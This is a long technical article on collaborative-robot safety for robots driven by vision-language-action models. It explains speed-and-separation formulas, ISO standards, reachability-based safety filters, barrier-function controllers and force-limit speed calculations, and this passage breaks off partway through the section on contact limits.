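# Human motion forecasting and speed-and-separation limits for robots driven by foundation models

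## Robots, the people near them, and the basic terms

Human motion forecasting predicts where a person's body will be from a fraction of a second to a few seconds ahead. Its main safety use in robotics is to help decide how fast a robot may move near a person and how close it may get. Safety standards already limit both for industrial robots, but engineers wrote those limits with programmed machines in mind, such as an arm that repeats one path all day in a measured cell. Some newer robots get their movements from a large neural network, and nobody can list their paths in advance.

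A two-armed robot at a packing bench might be moving metal brackets from a bin to a tray when a worker on the other side reaches in to straighten a crooked one. The robot's gripper is already on its way to the same tray. Before it meets the worker's hand, something has to determine whether the robot carries on, slows down, turns aside or stops.

### How the robot gets its movements

The network in such a robot is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern policies share. A visual encoder converts each camera image into numerical features. A language model combines those features with the instruction ("put the brackets in the tray") and, in many systems, with the current joint positions. An action decoder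 produces commands, such as hand velocities or joint torques.

Most of these policies learn by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, often by remote control, and the recordings pair what the cameras showed with what the operator did. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

π_θ is the policy, aₜ the operator's action at time t, o≤ₜ everything observed up to time t, and l the instruction. The sum runs over the steps of a demonstration, and E is the average over all demonstrations. A low value means the policy assigns high probability to what the operator did.

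The formula has no term for the distance to a person or the force on a wrist, and it doesn't penalize a broken finger more than a dropped bracket. The policy may learn to slow down near people if the operators did so in the recordings, but it can't learn that habit from recordings in which nobody stood near the robot. Plain imitation gives the policy no model of injury, though developers can add safety objectives to the training.

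Timing makes this worse because large networks take a while to run. OpenVLA, a widely studied open policy, has about seven billion weights. Some decoders generate a movement piece by piece, as a language model generates words, while others start from random noise and refine it over several passes. To avoid a full computation for every small movement, many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements from one call, which also makes the motion smoother. The robot carries out the chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the next call follows, typically some tenths of a second after the last.

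Executing movements in chunks creates what Li and colleagues call a visual "blind spot". Suppose a policy outputs 25 movements and the robot executes 50 per second, so that one chunk lasts half a second. A hand moving at two metres per second covers a metre in that time. If computing the chunk takes a tenth of a second, the robot is acting on an image 0.6 seconds old by the end of the chunk. The motor controllers correct the joints much more often, but only towards the commanded path, and they receive no information about the worker. Designers can discard the later part of each chunk and call the policy sooner, but this requires more computation and sometimes makes the motion rougher.

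A basic VLA policy maps images directly to movements, without predicting what a movement will do to the tray, the bracket or the arm in the way. Small errors can therefore build up. For example, a poor grasp leaves the scene in a state that few demonstrations contain, and the next action chunk starts from that state. Some systems add a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of a given robot action, but its predictions can be wrong.

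### Where these robots were working at the end of 2026

Robots of this kind were working in factories by late 2026, often as trials. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10 and introduced it as its most capable VLA model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the accompanying trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, built by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

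The robots succeeded in sorting brackets 96 percent of the time. Google DeepMind presented the trial as a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it covered, how long it ran or how fast the line moved. The production lines were in use, but it is unclear whether anyone worked within the robots' reach. The success rate measures only sorting, so it does not show whether the robots could hit someone nearby.

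Other companies plan larger deployments. Volvo has begun training Hexagon's AEON humanoids for its plant in Ghent and wants them in production by mid-2027, according to Guyot's *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (2026). The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

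Google DeepMind told the trade site The Robot Report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, which it released in July 2026, can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The company called this a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a Google DeepMind page that predates the release, described a similar stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A system can detect people most of the time and still not meet a reliability grade.

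Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds on a test of whether the model can find the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The test does not measure reactions to people, so it is only a loose guide to how quickly the model would respond to them, but a person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than a metre in 0.96 seconds.

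### Two kinds of limit, and how the rules arose

Industry has two main ways to let a person and a moving robot share a space. One is speed and separation monitoring (SSM), in which the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Scanners or cameras measure the gap between them, and the controller compares it with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. At the packing bench, the arm would start to slow as the worker leaned in and stop before the worker's hand reached it.

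Power and force limiting (PFL) is a mode of operation that allows contact if its force, pressure or energy stays below the limits for the body part struck. PFL would allow the gripper to brush the worker's forearm if it moved slowly enough and had no sharp edge. The object the robot is holding also matters, because a bracket can concentrate force on a few square millimetres, while a padded gripper would spread the same force over a larger area of the forearm.

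For most of the history of industrial robots, the usual protection was a fence with a gate and a switch that stopped the robot when the gate opened. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace the international rules from 2006, when the first edition of ISO 10218-1 set requirements for the robot itself. The standard treats a robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm without a tool or a task has no function yet. In 2011, a revision of that part appeared together with ISO 10218-2, which covers the finished installation, meaning the arm with its tool, workpieces and surroundings.

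The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 left much of collaborative work unspecified. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 filled this gap with what Hartmann and colleagues describe as the first comprehensive framework for collaborative work, including limits on force, pressure and speed. New editions of both parts of ISO 10218 followed in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO 10218-2 incorporated material from the specification, so the main standard now includes rules for collaborative work.

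Part 1 also expanded its vocabulary from 38 defined terms to 81. The additions include "separation distance" and "collaborative application". The second term emphasizes how the robot is used. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so calling the arm itself "collaborative" does little to establish whether a particular use is safe.

The new edition does not cover every robot a VLA policy might drive. The scope of Part 2 excludes household products, service robots to which the public has access, and the mobility hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). Humanoids are hard to classify under this scope. In a comment under the article in The Robot Report, a reader named Akshay Chalana took the new wording to mean that the standard can cover a factory humanoid as a manipulator, but not the hazards of its walking. This gap matters because a two-legged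 robot may fall over when the power goes off, whereas a fixed arm with working brakes stands still.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

"Safety-rated" refers to a measured reliability. A safety function is something the control system must do to reduce a risk, such as stopping the arm when a scanner detects a person. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grade depends partly on the circuit's design, how well it detects its own faults, and PFH_D, the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously.

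| Performance level | PFH_D, from | to below |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Collaborative robot applications commonly require performance level d (PL d), which limits the probability of a dangerous failure of a safety function to one in a million per hour. A robot on a single shift runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so a safety function exactly at the limit would fail dangerously about once in 500 years. Across 500 such robots, the expected number is one failure a year. If GXO ran 1,000 humanoids on two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year each, the expected number would be four failures a year for each safety function at the limit. Many of those failures would hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the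 robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

PFH_D mainly describes random hardware faults, such as a stuck relay, a failed sensor or a flipped memory bit. It does not cover a learned model's errors on working hardware. A VLA policy can misjudge the scene and send a gripper into someone's arm while every component works as intended. A policy's success rate, however high, therefore does not translate into a performance level.

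### Drawing a region around a person

To decide whether a robot's movement is safe, a controller needs a region where the person might be during that movement. The cautious choice is a reachable set, which contains every place a person or robot could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on speed or acceleration. If a hand can move at no more than two metres per second, its reachable set after half a second is a ball with a radius of one metre. The calculation does not depend on what the worker intends, and the hand cannot leave the ball in that time unless it exceeds the speed limit or the sensor got its starting position wrong. But the ball covers the whole packing bench, including many places the worker has no reason to reach.

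A forecaster, a learned model that predicts where a person's body will be, can give a much smaller region, but it is hard to know how much smaller the region should be. A prediction set is a region meant to contain the person's true future position with a stated probability. Its coverage is the share of true positions that fall inside it, and its miss rate is the share that fall outside.

Conformal prediction sets the size of a model's prediction sets from its errors on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. Suppose a forecaster predicts where a worker's wrist will be in half a second. Engineers run it on 999 held-out reaches, take one prediction from each, and measure its distance from the wrist's true position. For 99 percent coverage, they sort the distances from smallest to largest and pick the 990th, because 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. If that distance is 14 centimetres,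 the system then draws a ball with a 14-centimetre radius around each new forecast.

If a new reach resembles the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked together. In 990 of those places, the error is no larger than the distance the engineers picked, so the ball contains the wrist with a probability of at least 99 percent. This holds even for a poor forecaster, because its larger errors lead to a larger ball.

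With n held-out errors in ascending order and a permitted miss rate α, the rule selects the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A lower miss rate requires more data. With 999 reaches, the best possible guarantee is 99.9 percent, which uses the largest error. A miss rate of one in a million per forecast would take 999,999 reaches. That is still not equivalent to one dangerous failure in a million hours, because a robot makes many forecasts in an hour.

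The 99 percent is also an average over all kinds of reach. Suppose that one reach in twenty is a sudden grab at a falling part, and that the ball contains the wrist in only 85 percent of those grabs. If it contains the wrist in about 99.7 percent of ordinary reaches, the average is still about 99 percent. Most of the misses would then occur during fast, unplanned movements, when a collision is most likely to do harm.

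The 99 percent figure assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics. A case unlike the data on which a model was trained or calibrated is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the 99 percent figure no longer holds for such cases. OOD cases may include a worker with a stiff shoulder, a visitor who does not know the task, or the same crew after someone has moved the bins. The robot can also cause the change. If engineers record people beside a slow arm and then use the small prediction sets to let it move faster, people may start to reach differently.

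A safety filter is a separate program that checks each movement a policy proposes and changes or blocks the unsafe ones. When a new chunk arrives at the packing bench, the filter works out the space the arms would sweep, including the distance they need to stop, and compares it with the region the engineers chose around the worker. If the two overlap, the filter slows the arms, changes their path or stops them. Otherwise, it lets the chunk through. The filter can repeat this check many times during one chunk, using fresh sensor readings, and so cover much of the policy's blind spot.

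The size of the region largely determines how useful the robot is. With the one-metre ball, the arms stop nearly every time the worker reaches across the bench. With the 14-centimetre ball, they mostly keep working, but about one forecast in a hundred is wrong by more than the filter allows for. Some engineers would keep the large region, and others would accept contact too gentle to injure. Others rely on forecasts, or on training the policy to keep clear of people, or they treat the robot's uncertainty about its own actions as a further hazard. Whichever approach is used, the system must determine for each new chunk what the robot may do in the next half second.

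## Assume the person may move at full speed towards the robot

The most cautious approach is to assume that the nearest part of the worker's body is about to move straight towards the robot at a fixed top speed, and will keep moving until the arm has stopped. Standard speed and separation monitoring uses this assumption instead of predicting what the worker will do, so it applies even to a worker who is standing still or reading a label.

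This assumption removes the need to predict the person's movement, so a wrong prediction cannot break the limit. It doesn't matter whether the worker is new to the job or has just been startled, or whether today's shift resembles the recordings that engineers made last month. A VLA policy may propose a motion that no programmer would have written, but the calculation still uses only the robot's speed towards the person and its stopping time and distance. Engineers have to trust a short list of numbers, which they can measure or look up before the robot starts work. If the robot hits someone, an investigator can check the list to find the wrong number, which nobody can do with a policy's weights.

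### The protective separation distance, term by term

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the protective separation distance as a sum of six parts, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Annex L of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 gives the distance formulas. Hartmann and colleagues note that this annex is normative, so an installation has to follow it to comply.

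S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The person moves at speed v_h during the reaction time T_r, while the sensor measures, the controller computes and the brakes engage. The person then keeps moving at the same speed while the robot brakes. A robot that approaches at speed v_r and slows at a constant deceleration a takes v_r/a seconds to stop, so S_h = v_h(T_r + v_r/a).

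The robot is still moving at full speed v_r during the reaction time T_r, so it covers a distance S_r = v_r·T_r. S_s is its braking distance. Under constant deceleration a, its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so S_s = v_r²/(2a).

C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a body part can get past the sensor before being detected. Fingers, for example, can pass between the beams of a light curtain. For a curtain that reliably detects objects d millimetres across, the usual allowance is 8(d − 14) millimetres, so a 30-millimetre curtain adds 128 millimetres. A scanner that sweeps the floor at shin height needs a much larger allowance, because a worker can lean over the scanned area with an outstretched arm.

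Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts the robot's error at typically 0.1 millimetres, small enough to ignore. The error in the person's position is larger because it depends on the scanner's resolution and on how well the software aligns the scanner's measurements.

### The speed that a given gap allows

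In practice the controller knows the gap and needs the speed. If C now stands for the last three terms together, and S for the measured gap, the robot is at its limit when

v_r²/(2a) + v_r(T_r + v_h/a) + v_h·T_r + C = S

This is a quadratic equation in v_r, and its positive solution is the highest permitted speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the protective distance into a speed limit in this way. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the standard monitor in its experiments with a UR10e, a mid-sized industrial arm. It sets the human speed to 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time to 0.15 seconds, the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared and the margin C to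 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may approach at about 1.41 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, and at about 0.56 metres per second at 1 metre.

| Part of the gap | At 2 m (robot at 1.41 m/s) | At 1 m (robot at 0.56 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 114.2 cm | 60.1 cm |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 21.1 cm | 8.5 cm |
| Robot's braking distance | 39.7 cm | 6.4 cm |
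| Margin | 25.0 cm | 25.0 cm |

The distance the person is assumed to travel makes up more than half of the gap in both cases. Most of the time, the robot is slow because it must allow for the worker moving towards it at full speed, even though the worker isn't doing so.

The permitted speed towards the person falls to zero when the gap shrinks to C + v_h·T_r, which is 0.25 + 1.6 × 0.15 = 0.49 metres, and stays at zero for any smaller gap. Stronger brakes do not change this distance, because a stationary robot needs no braking, but they do allow higher speeds at larger gaps. Doubling the deceleration raises the permitted speed at 1 metre from 0.56 to about 0.91 metres per second.

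The limit applies only to the part of the robot's velocity directed towards the person, so an arm may move faster sideways or away. Parma and colleagues' controller checks this limit for pairs of points, one on the arm and one on the body, using 18 body points from a camera. A hand near the gripper can therefore slow the arm even when the worker's torso is far away.

### Why the monitor has to run outside the policy

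The limits become much stricter if the robot relies on its VLA policy to detect the worker. If one call to the policy takes 0.34 seconds and the rest of the system takes 0.15 seconds, the reaction time is 0.49 seconds. The permitted speed at 2 metres then falls from 1.41 to about 0.75 metres per second, and the robot must stand still when the worker is about 1.03 metres away, instead of 0.49 metres.

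Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the policy starts a new call at the moment the worker moves. If the robot first finishes a half-second action chunk, the reaction time rises to 0.99 seconds and the standstill distance to about 1.83 metres. A robot at the packing bench would hardly ever move towards the tray while someone stood on the other side.

A separate monitor with its own sensors avoids the delay. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a design in which a learned policy chooses a new goal about 5 times a second while a safety program checks the motion about 250 times a second. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 8 millimetres in the 4 milliseconds between checks.

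The required separation depends on reaction time as well as speed. The formula needs an upper limit on reaction time that always holds, not a typical or average value. An engineer can establish such a limit for a scanner and a small fixed program, but this is harder for a large network that shares a processor with other software.

### Where 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second come from

Human speed is the only number in the calculation that engineers cannot set or measure on their own equipment, so they take it from ISO 13855, which covers how far from a hazard to place light curtains, scanners and similar safeguards. Its basic formula for that distance is S = K × T + C, where K is the person's speed, T is the time the machine takes to stop and C is the intrusion distance. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm.

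Both values are older than collaborative robots. The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft European standard, *Safety of machinery; hand/arm speed; approach speed of parts of the body* (1993), and the final 1998 version became the basis for the international standard. According to the first international edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), K derives from data on approach speeds, and the distances suit population groups likely to be found in Europe. The data come from industrial experience. There were no separate figures for children, so the standard uses adult speeds for them.

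The 2010 edition, which India's standards body BIS also published, calls the speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". Decades of machines on which the values seem to have worked are real evidence, but they do not establish the fastest speed a person can reach. The edition excludes running, jumping and falling, and notes that such approaches may be faster or slower than its values. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) gives the same exclusion for the current edition. The standard's "worst case" therefore does not cover a worker who trips and falls towards the robot.

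American rules on stamping presses also use 1.6 metres per second, though for hands. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces the number to a German experiment of 1935, in which a researcher named Löbl timed five men, 79 times in all, as they let go of a press lever and reached for a target plate. The fastest reach averaged 1.58 metres per second. Löbl rounded this up and took it for the limit of human ability.

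Later experiments measured faster hand speeds. Garnett and colleagues summarize a 1987 study of 60 industrial workers in which the average was 1.34 metres per second, but workers in their twenties could exceed 2.0. In another study, nine young men averaged 2.24 metres per second when they reached down from buttons at shoulder height. Garnett and colleagues then recorded 30 men and 30 women aged 19 to 30 with motion-capture cameras. The 95th percentile was 1.51 metres per second when they reached from buttons at waist height, so the old value covered nearly everyone. It rose to 2.825 when the buttons were at shoulder height, and the old value then covered fewer than one in ten.

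The researchers had asked these young volunteers to move fast after a countdown, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast people move during an ordinary shift. But a worst-case limit is meant to cover the rare fast reach, and someone grabbing for a falling bracket may well move as fast as these volunteers did. The measured speeds are also averages over the whole reach, so the hand moved faster than the average for part of the way.

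Raising the assumed human speed from 1.6 to 2.825 metres per second, with Parma and colleagues' other values unchanged, lowers the permitted robot speed at 1 metre from 0.56 to about 0.25 metres per second and increases the standstill distance from 0.49 to 0.67 metres. If the monitor keeps 1.6 and a hand approaches at 2.825 metres per second from 1 metre away, the hand would touch the arm while the arm was still moving at roughly 0.18 metres per second, assuming the sensor measured the gap exactly. The robot would already have lost about two-thirds of its speed by braking as the hand approached, so an error of this kind tends to produce a slow collision.

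The robot can also make someone move quickly. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) addresses involuntary movements, such as a startled jerk of the arm, that people make near a moving robot. Its method limits the robot's speed to keep the probability of such a movement below a chosen value. In a first test with eleven participants, the method avoided these movements in the situation tested. The standard's formula treats the person's top speed as a constant, regardless of what the robot does.

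### Checking every movement before the robot makes it

The formula reduces the scene to distances and approach speeds. SARA shield, a safety filter from the Technical University of Munich, applies the same worst-case assumption to the whole arm and the whole body in three dimensions. Thumm and Althoff built the original version for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. That version has to prevent any contact with a moving robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends it to also permit contact below injury limits, and names it SARA shield, short for safe autonomous human-robot collaboration through reachability analysis.

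At the packing bench, the policy would output a goal, such as a position above the tray. The filter plans a path to that goal but considers only the next step, which lasts a few milliseconds. It attaches a failsafe trajectory to this step. The robot will follow this stopping motion if the filter cannot show that the robot's next movement is safe. The arm brakes along the path it was already taking, so an emergency stop does not swing the gripper off that path. Thumm and Althoff limit ordinary motion to gentle acceleration, but let the failsafe trajectory use the full braking ability that the manufacturer specifies.

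The filter next computes reachable sets for the worker and the robot, up to the end of that stop. It represents each body part as a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule around the worker's forearm starts at the measured position, with an allowance for measurement error, and grows at the assumed top speed. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to complete the step and stop, and the top speed is 2 metres per second, the capsule grows by 0.6 metres in every direction. The filter also encloses the space that each section of the robot sweeps through during the step and the stop.

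The filter then checks whether any section of the robot's capsules overlaps those of any body part, for each short interval until the robot is at rest. If none overlap, the robot carries out the step. If any do, the filter rejects the step, and the robot follows the failsafe trajectory from the last successful check. The procedure repeats every few milliseconds. Once the worker withdraws their hand, a new plan may pass, and the arm can resume before it has fully stopped.

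The proof that this always works is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later moment it has a failsafe trajectory that passed the check. If the next step also passes, the robot takes it and has a newer failsafe trajectory. If the step fails, the robot follows the older trajectory, which ends in a full stop. Either way, it can always stop before contact. The older check is still valid after the worker has moved because the capsules already contained every movement the worker could make until the robot came to rest.

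The proof does not depend on how the policy works, so it holds even if the policy is badly trained or its weights are random. This makes the method attractive for foundation models, whose behaviour nobody can derive from their weights. According to Thumm and colleagues, filters of this type can keep a robot running as little as about 0.2 metres from a person, provided that the system measures the person's pose continuously. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in an eighth of a second, so the robot has to be able to stop sooner than that, which in practice means moving slowly.

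The proof does have premises, and an engineer has to establish each of them for the real installation:

- No part of the body moves faster than the assumed speed. Thumm and Althoff use 2 metres per second for every joint, and the later version gives 1.6 as an example. The young volunteers' reaches from shoulder height would break both.
- The sensors find every body part, within a known error and a known delay. In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which is more accurate than the cameras on most shop floors. A second worker whom the sensors miss has no capsule at all.
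- The robot follows its planned path. The 2022 version assumes that it does so exactly, although Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for small deviations.
- A stopped robot is safe. A worker may still walk into it, and the original method does not count that as a failure.

The last of these is doubtful for legged robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the ISO 13855 formula to a humanoid behind a light curtain and finds two difficulties. The time the robot needs to stop depends on its balancing policy, which nobody has certified, and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so its own speed adds to the person's. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time it measured and restricts where and how fast the robot may walk. It presents the resulting distance as a bounded estimate,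 not a certified one. Measuring more stops would improve the estimate, but the robot could still take longer to stop in use than it did in any test.

### What the worst case costs

The main objection to this approach is that the robot gets little done. In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, a UR10e repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, while software replayed recorded human movements around it. Under the standard monitor, the arm averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes. Two controllers that the team designed completed 789 and 994 laps under the same conditions.

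The comparison overstates how much the worst-case assumption by itself slows the robot. The standard monitor could only slow the arm down on a fixed path, while both of the new controllers could also steer around the person. The size of the loss also depends on the measure used, since the slower of the new controllers was about five times better by average speed but nineteen times better by laps. The recordings also came from busy shared work, and in a cell that people enter twice an hour, the standard monitor would cause very little delay. Still, a robot that needs six minutes for a lap that others finish in under twenty seconds is of no use to a factory, and engineers in industry report a milder form of the same problem. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German companies that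 install robots, in which 75 percent of respondents found that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

One way to recover some of this loss without changing the assumption about the person is to choose a better path. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard speed limit but accounts for it when planning the path. If a direct path would bring the arm towards the worker at twice the permitted speed, the planner counts that stretch as taking twice as long. A detour that stays further from the worker may then be quicker. The planner updates the path at least five times a second as the worker moves, and it improved efficiency by up to 60 percent over standard methods. A poor choice of path slows the robot, but the separate speed limit still applies.

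Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, pursue the same goal with a slower method. Many robot cells have a protective field of fixed size around the arm, and the robot stops whenever a scanner detects someone inside it. A large field lets the robot move fast and still stop in time, but the robot also stops for people who are only walking past. A small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly. The best size depends on how much traffic passes the cell, which the engineers who install it usually don't know.

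The Fraunhofer researchers therefore mounted a camera in each of two working cells and recorded, over several shifts, where people stood and whether they were using the cell or passing by. Their program replays this traffic against several permissible field sizes, adds up the time lost to stops and slow movement for each, and recommends the size with the smallest total. In one cell, the protective distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, or about 17 percent. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9 percent on average.

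The learned part of this system never controls the robot. It recommends a field size, which a safety engineer reviews, and every available size already satisfies the worst-case formula with a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the camera software miscounts people, the cell may end up with an inefficient field, but the scanner still stops the robot in time. The two companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even so, they were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company to take part. They conclude that the method would be most useful before a cell goes into operation. Two cells are too few to show what the gain would be elsewhere.

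The gain is also small compared with what controllers achieve by adjusting the zone from moment to moment. Bajrami and colleagues cite Scalera and colleagues, who cut total task time by up to 60.8 percent relative to a fixed zone. In that setting, the system always knew the person's position accurately, which it would not on a shop floor.

### Using the person's measured acceleration

The standard monitor assumes that a worker is approaching at 1.6 metres per second, even when the worker is standing still. Parma and colleagues' controllers instead measure the worker's actual motion, including acceleration, and calculate how small the gap between worker and robot would become if the robot began an emergency stop now.

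As before, the calculation assumes that the robot moves at constant speed during the reaction time and then brakes steadily. It also assumes that the person's measured acceleration towards or away from the robot stays constant until the robot has stopped. The smallest gap between them, d_min, occurs at the beginning, at the end, or at a moment when they stop approaching each other and start to separate. The controller calculates the gap directly at these few moments, which is quick enough to repeat 500 times a second.

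The result goes into a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that a safety filter keeps from going negative, so that the robot stays in a safe region. Here the function is h = d_min − C, with C again at 0.25 metres. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant, 9.65 in the version that follows its path more closely. When h is 0.1 metres, it may fall by no more than about 0.97 metres per second. At 0.01 metres it may fall a tenth as fast, and at zero it may not fall at all. The robot therefore slows gradually as it nears the limit, and a larger γ would let it come close before it slows.

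For example, a worker 1 metre away may be walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second but slowing down by 2 metres per second squared. If the arm is moving at 0.56 metres per second, it needs about 0.38 seconds to react and stop. The standard monitor allows for the worker to move 60 centimetres in that time, while the new calculation allows for 46. If the worker is standing still, the new calculation allows for no movement.

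One of the two controllers follows the planned motion as closely as the barrier permits but can deviate from the path by any amount. The other can also slow its progress along the path, but it must stay inside a "tube" around the path.

| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitor | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| CBF, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
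| CBF, with slowing and a tube | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

The controller without a tube was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung widely into the operator's space. A robot that dodges like this may avoid one person but hit a shelf or a colleague. Adding the tube cut the average deviation by 63 percent, from 3.8 to 1.4 centimetres. The controller with the tube still missed 7 percent of its waypoints, and a VLA policy may not recover well when a filter moves the arm away from the intended grasp position.

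Assuming constant acceleration is a problem when a worker at rest suddenly grabs for a bracket. The worker shows no acceleration until the grab begins, so the calculation has allowed for no travel. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that human movement is jerky. They rely on the margin C to cover the error, and on rapidly repeating the calculation to correct it once the sensors detect the change. They also expect better sensors to help, now that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people.

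In their own test on a real arm, the margin was sometimes too small. When a person moved quickly towards the robot, h became negative, which means that the predicted gap had fallen below 0.25 metres. The arm was already braking or turning away, but sometimes it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues describe the state as potentially hazardous and suggest a larger C. But a larger C also raises the distance at which the robot must stand still, and a margin big enough for any sudden lunge would bring back much of the caution that the method was designed to remove. They plan to replace the constant acceleration with a probabilistic forecast of the person's motion, so that the margin can shrink.

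## Allow contact, but keep it below injury limits

A robot that must stop before anyone can reach it cannot hand a worker a bracket. Power and force limiting allows contact and only requires the arm to move slowly enough for its weight that hitting someone would not injure them. A wrong guess about the worker's next movement then results in at most a bump, and nobody has to predict what the policy will do.

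This approach suits a VLA policy because a program can measure an arm's speed many times a second, regardless of which movement comes next. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a simple filter that caps the kinetic energy, ½mv², at the end of an arm controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. If the policy commands a movement that is too fast, the filter substitutes the nearest one that stays under the cap. The proof that the energy stays under the cap holds for any policy. Choosing the cap is harder, since it depends on which body part the robot hits and with what.

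### From a force limit to a speed limit

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the standard's speed limit from a simple collision model. The robot is a mass m_R that arrives at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. m_R and m_H are effective masses, meaning the mass each side appears to have at the point of contact.

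As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The force peaks at that moment, and the spring then holds all the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost. That energy is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal, with F at the highest permitted force, gives the speed limit:

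v_max = F_max/√(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked. Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the method unchanged.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a force limit, stiffness and effective mass for each part of the body. For a hand, these are 140 newtons, 75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 3 kilograms, the reduced mass of the hand and robot is 0.5 kilograms, and the speed limit is 140/√(0.5 × 75,000), or about 0.72 metres per second.

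The chest has the same force limit and is a third as stiff, which by itself would allow a higher speed. But its effective mass is 40 kilograms, so it hardly recoils and the reduced mass rises to 2.79 kilograms. The speed limit is 140/√(2.79 × 25,000), or about 0.53 metres per second.

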